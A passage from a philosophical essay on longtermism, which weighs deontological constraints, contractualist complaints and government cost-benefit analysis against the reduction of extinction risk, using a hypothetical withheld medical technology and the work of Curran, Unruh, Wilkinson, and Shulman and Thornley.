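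They have two replies. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas consider a series of gambles, each with a slightly lower chance of winning than the one before and a far larger prize. Anyone who refuses to follow the series to its end must at some point turn down an arbitrarily large increase in the prize because of an arbitrarily small drop in its probability, which also seems unreasonable. The other reply is that the probabilities are not so small. It isn't fanatical to wear a helmet against a one-in-a-million risk, and Greaves and MacAskill put the chance that a well-spent billion dollars would avert a catastrophe from artificial intelligence at no less than one in 100,000. They concede that things are less clear for individual donors. If $10 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000, a gift of $10,000 lowers it by only one in a hundred billion. (They give one in ten billion, which does not follow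 from their own figures.)

The comparison with the helmet shows that such risks deserve attention, but not what we may do to other people to reduce them. A cyclist may wear a helmet against a one-in-a-million risk of death, but she may not knock down a pedestrian to avoid the same risk. The saboteurs have far more at stake than the cyclist, but they too would be harming someone else to reduce a risk.

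### The paralysis argument

So far the constraint against doing harm has protected the patients. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that anyone who takes it seriously must also apply it to the remote effects of her actions, and that it then forbids almost everything.

If you drive to the supermarket, you slightly delay other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, so your trip has a real chance of causing a different person to be born. Everything that person does is then partly a result of your trip, including her effects on who is born after her. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal. Eventually, people will die in crashes that would not have happened if you had stayed at home, and others will survive because a careless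 driver was never born. Over time, the deaths you cause and the deaths you prevent could each run into the thousands or even millions.

A consequentialist can treat the deaths and rescues as cancelling out, since you have no reason to expect more deaths than rescues, but someone who accepts the harm-benefit asymmetry can't. MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate this with a pair of enchanted dice. Rolling them earns you a dollar, but a low roll also saves a life and a high roll kills someone. On standard views about constraints, you must not roll, because the chance of saving a life does not make up for the chance of killing. Driving to the supermarket is like rolling the dice many times, with groceries in place of the dollar. If you sit still at home, people who could have lived will also die, but you will only have allowed their deaths, so on these views you should do as little as possible.

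MacAskill and Mogensen regard this conclusion as absurd and use it to challenge the asymmetries. They see one way to keep the asymmetries. The argument assumes that an action's foreseeable benefits are small compared with its unforeseeable effects on later generations, which is not true of an attempt to prevent a catastrophic pandemic, because it aims to benefit the whole long-run future. Such attempts would be permissible, but little else would, so a person who believes in constraints would have to devote her life to posterity. If that is right, constraints can't protect present people from longtermism as one might have hoped.

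James Lenman's work suggests a simpler solution, disregarding effects that nobody could foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that there is no fixed probability below which we may ignore a possible harm. If the chance that pressing a button will kill one person is just small enough to disregard, you should still reconsider on learning that it might kill a million.

*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* proposes a narrower idea of causation, on which a woman's marriage causes the birth of her child but her old schoolteacher does not, even if the child would never have existed without him. MacAskill and Mogensen resist such proposals with a case about a magician's box. The box contains a machine with millions of parts that nobody understands, and if someone presses the button on top, the person in the middle of the front row will die. Whoever presses the button kills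 her, however complicated the mechanism is. But everyone in that case knows who will die, whereas nobody knows who will die as a result of a trip to the supermarket.

### Unruh's answer

Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, agrees that calling the remote deaths unforeseeable is not enough. We can predict that somebody will die, but not who or when. Suppose you could pour a chemical into a well, knowing only that it will one day turn poisonous. You would have a strong reason not to, even though you could not name any victim.

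On her view, poisoning the well differs from driving to the supermarket because it raises the risk of harm to anyone who may drink from it. The drive doesn't raise anyone's risk, since for any particular person, living or future, it is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one. In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) therefore explores restricting the constraint, so that when an action does not increase anyone's *ex ante* risk of harm (the risk as judged before the outcome is known), the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. Staying at home then has no advantage over driving, and the paralysis argument fails.

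MacAskill and Mogensen had already considered a similar answer and rejected it because of a case from Frances Kamm. A community could buy an ambulance that will run over a pedestrian when this is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board, and nobody can stop it from doing so. Each person has the same chance as everyone else of needing the ambulance and of being in its way, so everyone is safer if the community buys it. MacAskill and Mogensen think buying it would still be wrong.

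This is a difficulty for Unruh's restriction, though perhaps not a fatal one. Communities run ambulances that speed through traffic and occasionally kill someone, and most people accept this because it makes everyone safer. Kamm's ambulance seems objectionable because at some point it heads toward a particular pedestrian who could have been spared. When a trip to the supermarket leads to a car crash two centuries later, nothing comparable happens in between. A defender of the restriction could say that the constraint applies again once somebody's risk rises in this way.

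Unruh's answer does not help to justify the saboteurs' actions. They lower each patient's chance of survival by ten percentage points, so the constraint applies to them in full.

### When imposing a risk is wrong

If a constraint protects people against increased risk, it can't forbid every increase. Driving, cooking for guests and using a gas oven all put other people in some danger. Unruh draws on Woollard's idea that constraints exist because people's bodies and belongings are their own. A person who could never do anything that might harm someone else would hardly have control over her own body. So Unruh thinks we may impose a risk when it is small enough and a ban on that kind of behaviour would seriously restrict our lives. Someone may not drop stones from her balcony onto the pavement for fun, because a ban on doing so would barely restrict her life.

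Reducing a risk elsewhere can sometimes make up for imposing one. In one of Unruh's examples, Anna releases extra waste into a river while filtering out an equal amount. Nobody is in more danger than before, so she may do it. The saboteurs can't use this defense, because the protection they give each patient is far smaller than the chance of survival they take away.

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, discusses Sven Ove Hansson's proposal that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, though sufficiently good reasons can override it. Knutsson does not rely on rights, but he agrees that whoever imposes a risk has to justify it, and that larger benefits to other people are not always enough. A risk is harder to justify when the possible harm is severe, when the people exposed have not agreed to it, and when somebody else makes the decision or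 gets the benefit.

By these standards, releasing the technology may be wrong, since the billions of people it puts at slightly greater risk have not consented. But its purpose is to save lives. Knutsson thinks it is right to drive a badly injured person to hospital somewhat less cautiously than usual, slightly increasing the risk to pedestrians, if this gives the injured person a good chance of avoiding chronic pain. Releasing the technology is similar, except that it risks killing everyone. The saboteurs would therefore struggle to show that they were only stopping other people from doing wrong.

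Knutsson also argues that it is especially hard to justify risking great harm to someone for a *pure benefit*, one that does not reduce anything bad. Nobody should drive recklessly through a crowd to make another person's pleasure more intense. Creating a new person with a good life is one of his possible examples of a pure benefit. He doubts that lives have positive value at all, but his point does not depend on that. Protecting living people from extinction is not a pure benefit, and it accounts for 8,000 of the expected lives on the saboteurs' side. The rest are the lives of people who would otherwise never have existed.

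## Justifying a burden to each person who bears it

Suppose one of the patients learns that the inventors kept the technology to themselves and asks them to justify that decision to her. They could cite the number of lives they expected to save. But no single person gains that total, and she could reply that she lost a 10% chance of staying alive. T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism* makes this kind of justification the test of right and wrong. An act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject, on her own behalf, any principle that would allow it.

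Curran explains in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that contractualists limit the grounds on which a person may reject a principle. She may appeal only to how the principle affects her, not to the total welfare in the world. Her *complaint* is stronger the more she stands to lose. Whoever makes the decision compares one person's complaint with another's and never adds complaints together. Even a billion people's headaches therefore can't outweigh one person's death.

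*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) uses an example to show the appeal of justifying a burden to each person who bears it. A runaway train is about to kill an unconscious man, and a bystander can stop it, but this will make everyone on board late. It seems she must stop it however many passengers there are. One explanation is that nobody suffers the sum of the delays, since each passenger would be only a little late, while the man would lose his life.

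### Each person's prospects, or how people actually fare

When the results of an act are uncertain, a person's complaint can depend on her prospects beforehand (*ex ante*) or on how she actually fares (*ex post*). In one of Curran's examples, exactly one person in a group of a million will die of a disease unless everybody takes a pill, and nobody knows who. The pill causes nausea, which for each person is worse than a one-in-a-million risk of death. Ex ante, everyone has a complaint against taking the pill and nobody has a complaint against going without it. Ex post, one person will die without it, and her complaint outweighs anyone's complaint about nausea.

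In the medical case, each patient loses about 100,000 times as much as anyone else gains. The patients therefore have by far the strongest ex ante complaints, so the group must not withhold the technology. The number of people on each side makes no difference. The verdict would be the same with only one patient, even though withholding the technology would then save 8,000 lives in expectation and lose a tenth of a life.

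Ex post, leaving aside how likely each death is, a person who would die in an extinction that the technology caused has as strong a complaint as a patient whom the technology could have cured, because each would lose her life. Many contractualists think that in a tie one may, or even must, save the greater number. An extinction would kill eight billion people and the technology would cure about 100,000, so on this reading the group should withhold it.

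Some philosophers deny that the numbers matter even when individual claims are equally strong. Moreno's *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, in Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (2022), begins from a case by John Taurek. Five people each need a fifth of your supply of a drug to survive, and a sixth, David, needs all of it. Taurek asks for whom it would be better if five people lived instead of one. It would be better for each of the five and worse for David, but the larger number is not itself better for anybody. Weyma Lübbe concludes that you should toss a coin, which gives each of the six a 50% chance. In the medical case, this would mean tossing a coin between the patients and all of humanity.

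### Complaints about something that will probably never happen

The tie arises only because we ignored how unlikely the extinction is. If contractualists always ignored probability, they would forbid far too much. Curran imagines a new flight path that would save many passengers time but expose the only inhabitant of an island to a tiny risk that a plane will fall on him. If his complaint counted as a complaint about certain death, no amount of convenience could justify the route. Curran therefore discounts each ex post complaint by the probability that the policy determines whether the person suffers the harm.

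How much this matters depends on whether the risks to different people are independent. Moreno compares a ship that may sink with a thousand people aboard and a disease that threatens a thousand people separately. In both cases you can raise each person's chance of survival by one in a thousand, which saves one life in expectation. On the ship, everyone lives or everyone dies, so you have only a 0.1% chance of saving anybody, whereas with the disease you have a 63% chance of saving at least one person.

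Extinction is like the ship. Each of the eight billion people has a complaint of death discounted to a millionth of its full strength. The patients' chances are independent, so the group can be almost certain that about 100,000 of them would live if it released the technology. Once we discount in this way, the ex post verdict agrees with the ex ante one. (If the technology worked for all of the patients or none of them, each would have a complaint at a tenth of full strength, which is still 100,000 times as strong as anyone else's.)

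We can isolate the effect by reducing the number of patients to 10,000, about 1,000 of whom the technology would save. If the technology exposed everyone alive to a separate one-in-a-million risk of death, about 8,000 people would die, and an ex post contractualist who lets numbers break ties would withhold it. If it instead carried a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone at once, she would release it, even though the expected number of deaths is the same.

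Curran accepts this kind of result. In her own example, a philanthropist, Arthur, can pay to treat ten dying patients or to halve a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe kills all hundred million people in a country. Reducing the risk would save fifty lives in expectation. But Arthur can't tell the ten that fifty other people would have died if he had helped them, because he is almost sure that nobody else would have. Curran thinks expected values matter only as a guide to what we can really expect to happen, and so to what we can say to the people we fail to help.

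That is a reasonable account of what Arthur could say to the ten, but it is harder to accept as a policy towards extinction. It would be odd if the 8,000 scattered deaths justified withholding the technology but an equal expected loss from a risk of extinction did not, since only extinction would leave nobody to recover.

Moreno reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. A person who refuses to add up claims should look for the individuals with the strongest ones. Because so many people are still to come, the worst-off person who will ever live, and the one we could benefit most, are probably in the far future. But our chance of helping any of those people is tiny, which weakens their claims accordingly. Moreno therefore recommends focusing on the near to medium term, perhaps the next few centuries, and would include work against extinction if it had a good enough chance of success.

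### Adding up only complaints of similar size

Pairwise comparison, which never adds complaints together, implies that we should save one person from death rather than ten from quadriplegia, because death is worse. Most people would save the ten. On *partially aggregative* views, complaints can be added together if each is large enough to be relevant to the strongest complaint on the other side, so enough cases of quadriplegia can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

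On Alex Voorhoeve's account, a smaller harm is relevant to a larger one only if you may avoid it yourself rather than save a stranger from the larger one. You may let a stranger die to avoid being paralysed but not to avoid a headache, so only the paralysis is relevant to the death. Curran applies this test to risk. Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a road with poor visibility. Most people think he must cross despite a very small risk that a car will kill him, so a tiny risk of death is not relevant to a large one. In the medical case, if you could give a dying stranger an extra 10% chance of survival by cycling 35 miles, the one-in-a-million danger of the ride would not excuse staying at home, though the effort might. On this test, everyone else's complaints cannot be added together to outweigh the patients', so the group should release the technology.

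A partial aggregator could instead first ask whether the harms are comparable and then discount for probability. Both harms are death, so they are comparable and the eight billion complaints would count. After discounting, they would equal 8,000 lives, which is too few to outweigh the original million patients but enough to outweigh the smaller group, of whom only 1,000 would survive.

Curran replies that this order would rule out the flight path, because the islander's possible death would make everyone's convenience irrelevant before anyone asked how likely he was to die. This is a strong objection to the procedure as a general theory, but it has less force in the medical case, where people on both sides could die and no trivial interest is at stake.

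### Malaria nets and volcanoes

These views also support an argument for spending on global health. Contractualists should help the people with the strongest complaints, and gifts to reduce existential risk barely change any one person's prospects, so they should give instead to organisations like the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets. If saving a life costs $4,000, as estimated earlier, and protecting one person costs $4, a figure assumed for illustration, then a gift of $10,000 protects 2,500 people and raises each one's chance of survival by one in a thousand. If a billion dollars lowers the risk from AI by one in 100,000, as Greaves and MacAskill estimate, the same gift would improve each living person's chances by one in ten billion, which is ten million times smaller than the gain to each person given a net.

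The argument works less well for bednets than this suggests, at least ex ante. If $10,000 could instead buy a treatment that is certain to save one sick woman, she would have a complaint a thousand times as strong as that of anyone who needs a net. A contractualist who judges by each person's prospects would have to pay for her treatment, although the nets would save two and a half lives in expectation. The case for nets is better ex post. One person's risk of dying from malaria is largely independent of another's, so $10,000 of nets has roughly a 92% chance of saving somebody, and a large programme is almost certain to save many people.

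The ex ante view has still stranger results. Curran describes a hundred million people who each have a 0.005% risk of developing a fatal disease. A cheap pill would protect them all, but the same money could instead cure Arthur, who already has the disease. Without the pill, about 5,000 people will die. The ex ante contractualist still cures Arthur, because each of the others faces only a 0.005% risk beforehand. Donors who are unsure which moral theory is right might give this one some weight, but this verdict is a good reason not to give it much.

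Ordinary disaster planning is a problem for both kinds of contractualist. In another of Curran's cases, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing a city of ten million people. The government can protect the city or pay to cure Donald, who will otherwise die. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but Donald has the strongest complaint whether we judge by prospects or by discounted outcomes. Curran agrees that this is hard to accept, and she offers contractualists two possible responses.

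Those who think a burden must be justified to each person who bears it could assess whole programmes rather than single projects. A government that protects many cities from many hazards can expect to save lives eventually, even if each project will probably prove unnecessary. But this helps only when success is nearly certain. If a programme has a 70% chance of saving lives, the people it would save have weaker complaints than someone who will certainly die without treatment, and adding up their complaints would require partial aggregation. Assessing whole programmes could also allow useless projects to continue as part of a successful programme. The approach hardly helps the group in the medical case. After a thousand similar decisions, it would have had only about a 0.1% chance of preventing an extinction, and about a hundred million patients would have died.

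Curran also suggests that flood defences and earthquake-proof buildings reliably work when disaster strikes. Their chance of saving someone is low only because disasters are rare, and that chance grows over time. She thinks attempts to shape the far future are different because we don't know how to control it. That is a fair point about many longtermist projects, but not about all efforts to prevent extinction. A good system of pandemic defences might work as reliably as an earthquake-proof building, and it could protect everyone alive. If a programme lowered the risk of extinction within their lifetimes by ten percentage points, each of them would have as strong a complaint against cancelling it as a patient has against losing the technology.

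### People who will never exist

So far, only living people's complaints about extinction have been counted. If 10¹⁶ future people could also have complaints, pairwise comparison would still give the same result, since none of them stands to lose more than a patient does. But a partial aggregator who discounted for improbability last would then weigh ten billion expected lives against the patients' 100,000.

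People who are never born probably could not have a complaint. On Curran's definition, a person has a complaint if she would be better off under another option, and people who are never born do not exist to be worse off.

In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran avoids the non-identity problem by assuming that future people have the same kinds of complaint as we do and that their number is fixed. Even then, she argues, their complaints are too weak to compete with those of people we can help now. But extinction matters to longtermists mainly because it affects how many people there will be, and her second assumption excludes that effect. If possible people could complain too, their complaints would still be weak ex ante, because any particular possible person has a minute chance of being born, and a one-in-a-million change in humanity's prospects hardly alters that chance.

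We could count the missing welfare as a loss without supposing that anyone has a complaint about it. In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek accept that future welfare should count for less because humanity may die out whatever we do. But they think that when our own choices create the risk of extinction, we should count all the welfare that would be lost. A contractualist could agree that this measures how bad extinction would be, but would not let anyone reject a principle on that ground.

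The philosopher Johann Frick gives a different reason to care about humanity's survival. He argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, somewhat as a species or a culture may be, and that the proper response to this value is to preserve humanity rather than to create as many happy people as possible. On this view, extinction would be a terrible loss even if adding a happy person to the world is neither good nor bad. The loss would not grow in proportion to the number of people who might have lived, so the figure of 10¹⁶ would lose most of its importance.

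Scanlon meant contractualism to cover only what people owe to one another, which leaves room for values like this one. A contractualist can therefore agree with Frick and give her own money to protect humanity, just as people may devote their lives to saving a dying language. It is much less clear that she could justify to a patient the loss of a treatment on this ground, since people may not keep medicine from their neighbours to save a language.

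### Wilkinson's impossibility results

Many critics of longtermism think that one outcome can't be worse than another unless it is worse for somebody. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, argues that this position requires giving up more than they realise. In each of his results, he shows that a set of plausible principles can't all be true if benefiting future people is never better than benefiting present ones.

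In a simple version, Ann is alive now and two other people will live later, but who those two are depends on what we do. In the table, 1 stands for a great life, 0 for a life that is okay and worth living, and a dash for someone who never exists.

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev | Ella |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great present | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Great future | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Rearranged | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – |

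The great present is better for Ann than the great future and worse for nobody, since no later person exists in both. So the critic denies that the great future is better. Wilkinson shows that she must then reject at least one of these premises:

- Anonymity. If two outcomes contain the same number of people at the same levels of welfare, they are equally good, whoever those people are.
- Same-Person Pareto. If exactly the same people exist in two outcomes, and one outcome is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it is better.
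- Transitivity. If one outcome is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.

The great future and the rearranged outcome both contain two great lives and one okay life, so they are equally good by Anonymity. The rearranged outcome contains the same people as the great present, and Ben is better off in it, so it is better than the great present by Same-Person Pareto. The great future is therefore also better than the great present, by Transitivity.

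A critic who cares about whether anybody is made worse off would most naturally drop Anonymity and say that two outcomes with identical patterns of welfare can differ in value because of who is in them. That may not trouble her, since it was roughly her view already. But Wilkinson has a second result that uses a weaker premise in place of Anonymity, namely that any two outcomes with the same number of people are comparable. To escape both results while keeping Pareto and Transitivity, she has to hold that some outcomes with the same number of people are not comparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. She would then often have no guidance on policies that affect who is born, which include most policies with long-lasting effects.

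Wilkinson extends the argument to risk by adding premises about tiny changes in probability, much like those in Beckstead and Thomas's series of gambles. He concludes that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a far better future can be better than a guaranteed benefit to everyone alive.

The basic result doesn't settle the case of extinction, because the two outcomes it compares contain the same number of people. Its three premises are compatible with refusing to compare populations of different sizes. To cover larger future populations, Wilkinson adds a fourth premise that if one outcome is better than another, adding one person with an excellent life to the better outcome doesn't make it the worse of the two. Even then, he assumes that some people will live later whatever we do. An average utilitarian who thinks there is a limit to how good a life can be could accept all four premises and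 still prefer an outcome in which a very happy present generation is the last.

Contractualists also have a reply to Wilkinson that other critics lack. His results are about which outcomes are better, and he says he isn't claiming that we ought to do whatever is best for the long-term future. A contractualist can accept every premise, agree that the great future is better, and still hold that nobody may impose the burden of pursuing it on Ann if she has the strongest complaint. The contractualist has to admit that morality sometimes forbids the better outcome, but anyone who would stop the train for the man on the track, however many passengers it delayed, may already accept that.

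## How far the interests of people alive today already support risk reduction

In the medical case, living people's interest in their own survival is too weak a reason to withhold the technology. But many other ways of lowering the risk cost people only money, and governments have a standard method for deciding how much safety is worth.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply that method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They conclude that the United States should spend much more on preventing them, even if future generations do not matter. They also think longtermists should commit to not pushing governments beyond what their citizens are willing to pay for.

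### The cost-benefit calculation

Cost-benefit analysis compares what a policy costs with people's *willingness to pay* for it, the most they would pay for its benefits. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. Economists call this amount the *value of a statistical life*. They estimate it by asking people what they would pay, or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

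Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year package of measures. It includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They define a *global catastrophe* as an event that kills at least five billion people, which is a lower bar than an existential catastrophe because humanity might recover. Their calculation has five steps:

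1. The package lowers the probability of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand.
2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five billion out of fewer than nine billion people. Each American's risk of death therefore falls by at least 0.055 points.
3. Among 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million each, the lowest official figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
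5. Suppose the government pays for everything at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year, the highest rate that American regulators use, reduces the benefit to $646 billion.

The package costs less than $400 billion, so it passes a cost-benefit test. About 80% of the years of life it saves would go to Americans already alive, and their share of the benefit, about $517 billion, alone exceeds the cost.

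If everyone paid the same, each American would contribute about $1,200 over the decade, and their risk of death would fall by about one in 1,800. At $7 million per statistical life, that reduction is worth $3,850 to the average person, or just under $2,000 after discounting. The average person would therefore gain, but cost-benefit analysis compares total costs with total benefits, so a package can pass even if some people lose. Someone willing to pay less than about three-fifths of the average for their own safety, perhaps because they are poor, would lose unless richer people paid more of the cost.

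By the same method, at $7 million per life, withholding the technology in the medical case would cost the patients $700 billion and give everyone alive protection worth $56 billion in total. A government that followed cost-benefit analysis would therefore release it.

### How much the result depends on the estimates

Shulman and Thornley take most of their risk estimates from Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Combining these gives a 17% chance of a global catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe this decade is then about 1%, roughly ten times her risk of dying in a car accident.

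Ord's figures date from 2020, and the main AI forecasts and surveys that Shulman and Thornley cite are from 2021 and 2022. AI has advanced quickly since then, so a calculation made today could reasonably start from different figures.

The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is the authors' own judgment. They suggest that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of the ways the world might be, given the evidence. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is a better estimate. But with a starting risk of 1.85%, a reduction of 0.1 points would remove about a twentieth of the risk, and 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter. If the starting risk were only a tenth as high, the package would have to remove over half of it to achieve even the lower figure.

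There is some room for error. On the cautious assumptions above, a $400 billion package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. With the Department of Transportation's main figure of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, a reduction of 0.025 percentage points would be enough.

Most of the spending can also be justified separately, as protection against pandemics like COVID-19. About $300 billion of the $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise would go to pandemic defences. One estimate puts COVID-19's cost to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the defences' annual cost. Such pandemics have happened about once a century, an annual risk of 1%, so the defences would have to prevent one in five. That may be optimistic, but the calculation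 doesn't depend on guesses about events that have never happened. The other $20 billion, for nuclear and AI measures, would pay for itself if the measures lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.003 percentage points.

### Why people do not already buy this protection

Shulman and Thornley say governments have not funded the package, despite its apparent value, partly because people find it hard to grasp how likely or how large such a catastrophe would be. They also see a collective action problem. Almost everyone would benefit from a safer world, but anyone who campaigns for one bears much of the burden and receives only a tiny share of the benefit.

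*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) suggests another reason. In their model, a selfish person's discount rate is roughly her own annual risk of death plus the annual risk of human extinction, because either could stop her from enjoying a future benefit. If her own risk is 1% a year, a benefit twenty years away keeps about 82% of its value. If she learns that there is also a 1% annual risk of extinction, it keeps only about 67%. People who take extinction seriously therefore become less willing to invest in the future, including in measures that would prevent extinction.

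This effect should matter most for projects that take decades to work. Discounting hardly affects a measure that lowers the risk this year, because its benefits are immediate. Growiec and Prettner's model also implies that a purely selfish person has no reason to treat extinction differently from any other cause of death. She should spend money on preventing it only as long as that buys her more safety than a safer car or a medical check-up would.

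### Saving present lives more cheaply elsewhere

A policy that passes a cost-benefit test is better than doing nothing, but it may not be the best use of the money. Someone who counts only living people, but counts all of them equally, could object that other programmes save lives for far less.

The package has a 0.1% chance of preventing five billion deaths, so it would save about five million lives worldwide in expectation. That is $80,000 per life, compared with $4,000 for bednets. If the chance is 0.5%, the authors' preferred estimate, the package costs $16,000 per life, and bednets would still save four times as many people for the same money.

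Some parts of the package may be much cheaper than the average. Counting only the lives of people alive today, a billion dollars would have to lower the risk of extinction by about one in 32,000 to compete with bednets. Greaves and MacAskill's minimum estimate for AI safety, one in 100,000, implies a cost of $12,500 per living person saved, and a larger effect would lower that cost. Nobody knows the effect of such work precisely enough to say whether the best spending on AI would be better or worse than bednets.

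Shulman and Thornley have a good reply for governments. American agencies already approve transport and environmental rules that cost millions of dollars for each American life saved, and the package would save them more cheaply than many of these rules do. Rejecting the package would not normally send the money to malaria clinics. The objection has more force against a donor who cares only about people alive now and could give to either cause.

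### Why Shulman and Thornley would stop there

A *strong longtermist policy*, in Shulman and Thornley's sense, starts from the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. A government following such a policy might pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that pose even very small risks. It might build underground colonies whose residents live permanently cut off from everyone else and train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Very cautious regulation could also deprive people of cures for diseases.

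They call such a policy *democratically unacceptable*, meaning that a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it, because it would lose the support of most citizens. This is mainly a prediction about politics. They think there are also clear moral objections to imposing such policies, but they don't rely on them here. A policy made popular by persuasion or propaganda would pass their test but could still be unfair to the people it disadvantaged.

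They also argue that longtermists would lose little by accepting the limit. The best measures against existential risk, such as AI safety research and better biosecurity, already pass a cost-benefit test. Additional measures would achieve less because they overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer research might halve the first probability, and a monitoring network might halve the second. Whichever measure came first would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, and the second would reduce it by only another quarter of a point.

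A longtermist could agree that returns diminish, as in this example, and still think the next step worth an enormous sacrifice. The second measure halves the remaining risk, and if 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, a reduction of a quarter of a percentage point saves 25 trillion of them in expectation. Some measures also make others more effective. For example, detecting a new pathogen early is much more useful if factories are ready to make a vaccine.

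On Shulman and Thornley's own estimates, the package would lower the decade's risk from 1.85% to 1.35%, leaving more than two-thirds of it in place. A full cost-benefit policy would go further, since it would fund everything that passed the test, and further still if countries shared the bill. A measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the United States alone on the cautious figures, but could be worthwhile for a group of countries. Even so, Shulman and Thornley do not rule out large reductions in risk from measures that would fail the test. The most doubtful cases are measures whose main drawback is not expense, such as keeping a dangerous technology off the market for years. If that worked, it might reduce the risk more than all the spending on defences, but it could fail a cost-benefit test because people would miss out on the technology's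 benefits.

### What citizens would pay for the far future

Some projects would do a lot for the long-run future and very little for anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley call these *pure longtermist goods*. Their main example is refuges in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. A refuge would save hardly any of the people alive today, so their safety alone would not justify building one.

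But people also care about things that do not benefit them. Following Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, Shulman and Thornley think cost-benefit analysis should include citizens' *altruistic willingness to pay*, which is what they would give up to uphold their moral commitments. There are American precedents. When the Department of Justice assessed a rule on access to buildings, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year to pure longtermist goods, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them, which Shulman and Thornley think would pay for extensive refuges. Longtermists who want more should persuade their fellow citizens, and some surveys of moral opinion suggest they could.

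When the tax is $5 a year, this is an attractive way to let people's ideals influence policy. Consistent accounting would also have to subtract whatever opponents would pay to avoid the project. Because rich people can pay more, their moral views would count for more.

The method is much less attractive when a few people bear most of the burden. Withholding the medical technology means a net loss of 92,000 expected lives, or $644 billion at $7 million each. If each of the eight billion people alive would pay a little over $80 to protect future generations from that one-in-a-million risk, the analysis would favour withholding it. The patients would lose as much as before, and only how much other people cared about future generations would have changed. Shulman and Thornley do not defend this result, since they discuss public spending, where the cost is easier to share. But it shows that a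 limit based on total willingness to pay does not protect everyone who might have to make a sacrifice.

### Committing to the limit

A longtermist might accept the limit for now and plan to ask for more once governments have funded everything that passes the test. Or she might support it in public while lobbying for more in private. Shulman and Thornley reject both strategies. They think longtermists have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences, and that committing to this would also serve longtermist aims.

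They compare the situation to Parfit's hitchhiker case. A man is stranded in the desert, and a driver will take him to town only if she believes he will pay her when they arrive. Once he is safe, he will have no selfish reason to pay. If she can tell that he wouldn't pay, she will leave him there, so he would do better if he could commit in advance to paying.

Longtermists are in the hitchhiker's position because they need other people's cooperation. They are willing to campaign against catastrophes, which would benefit everyone. But if other people suspect that longtermists would use political power to impose large sacrifices, they may keep them out of power, and both present and future people would be worse off. A credible commitment to the limit removes that fear. It also keeps groups with different moral views from wasting effort on lobbying against each other.

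The commitment is hard to make credible. A strong longtermist who gained unaccountable power might think that breaking the agreement was the best thing she could do for the future, just as the hitchhiker would be better off if he kept his money. Her sincerity today is therefore weak evidence of what she would do then. Shulman and Thornley suggest that longtermists speak in favour of the limit, build a reputation for cooperation, and support laws and executive orders that apply it to government decisions. Legal rules are the most useful of these because they don't depend on anyone's continued good intentions, but they would bind agencies and not a private group that kept a discovery to itself.

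### Delaying a technology that saves lives

Spending on pandemic defences serves both present people and the long-run future, but delaying a technology may help the long-run future while harming present people. Suppose that an advanced technology would end all deaths from disease, ageing and accidents, but that releasing it carries some risk of extinction. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 0.73%, die each year. If only people alive today count, a year's delay prevents more deaths than it allows only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

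If the technology had a 10% chance of killing everyone, a year of safety work would therefore have to remove about a fourteenth of that risk. If the chance were below 0.7%, no amount of progress in that year could justify the wait. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, by contrast, a year's delay would be justified if it lowered the risk by about six in a billion, which is less than a millionth of that 0.7%.

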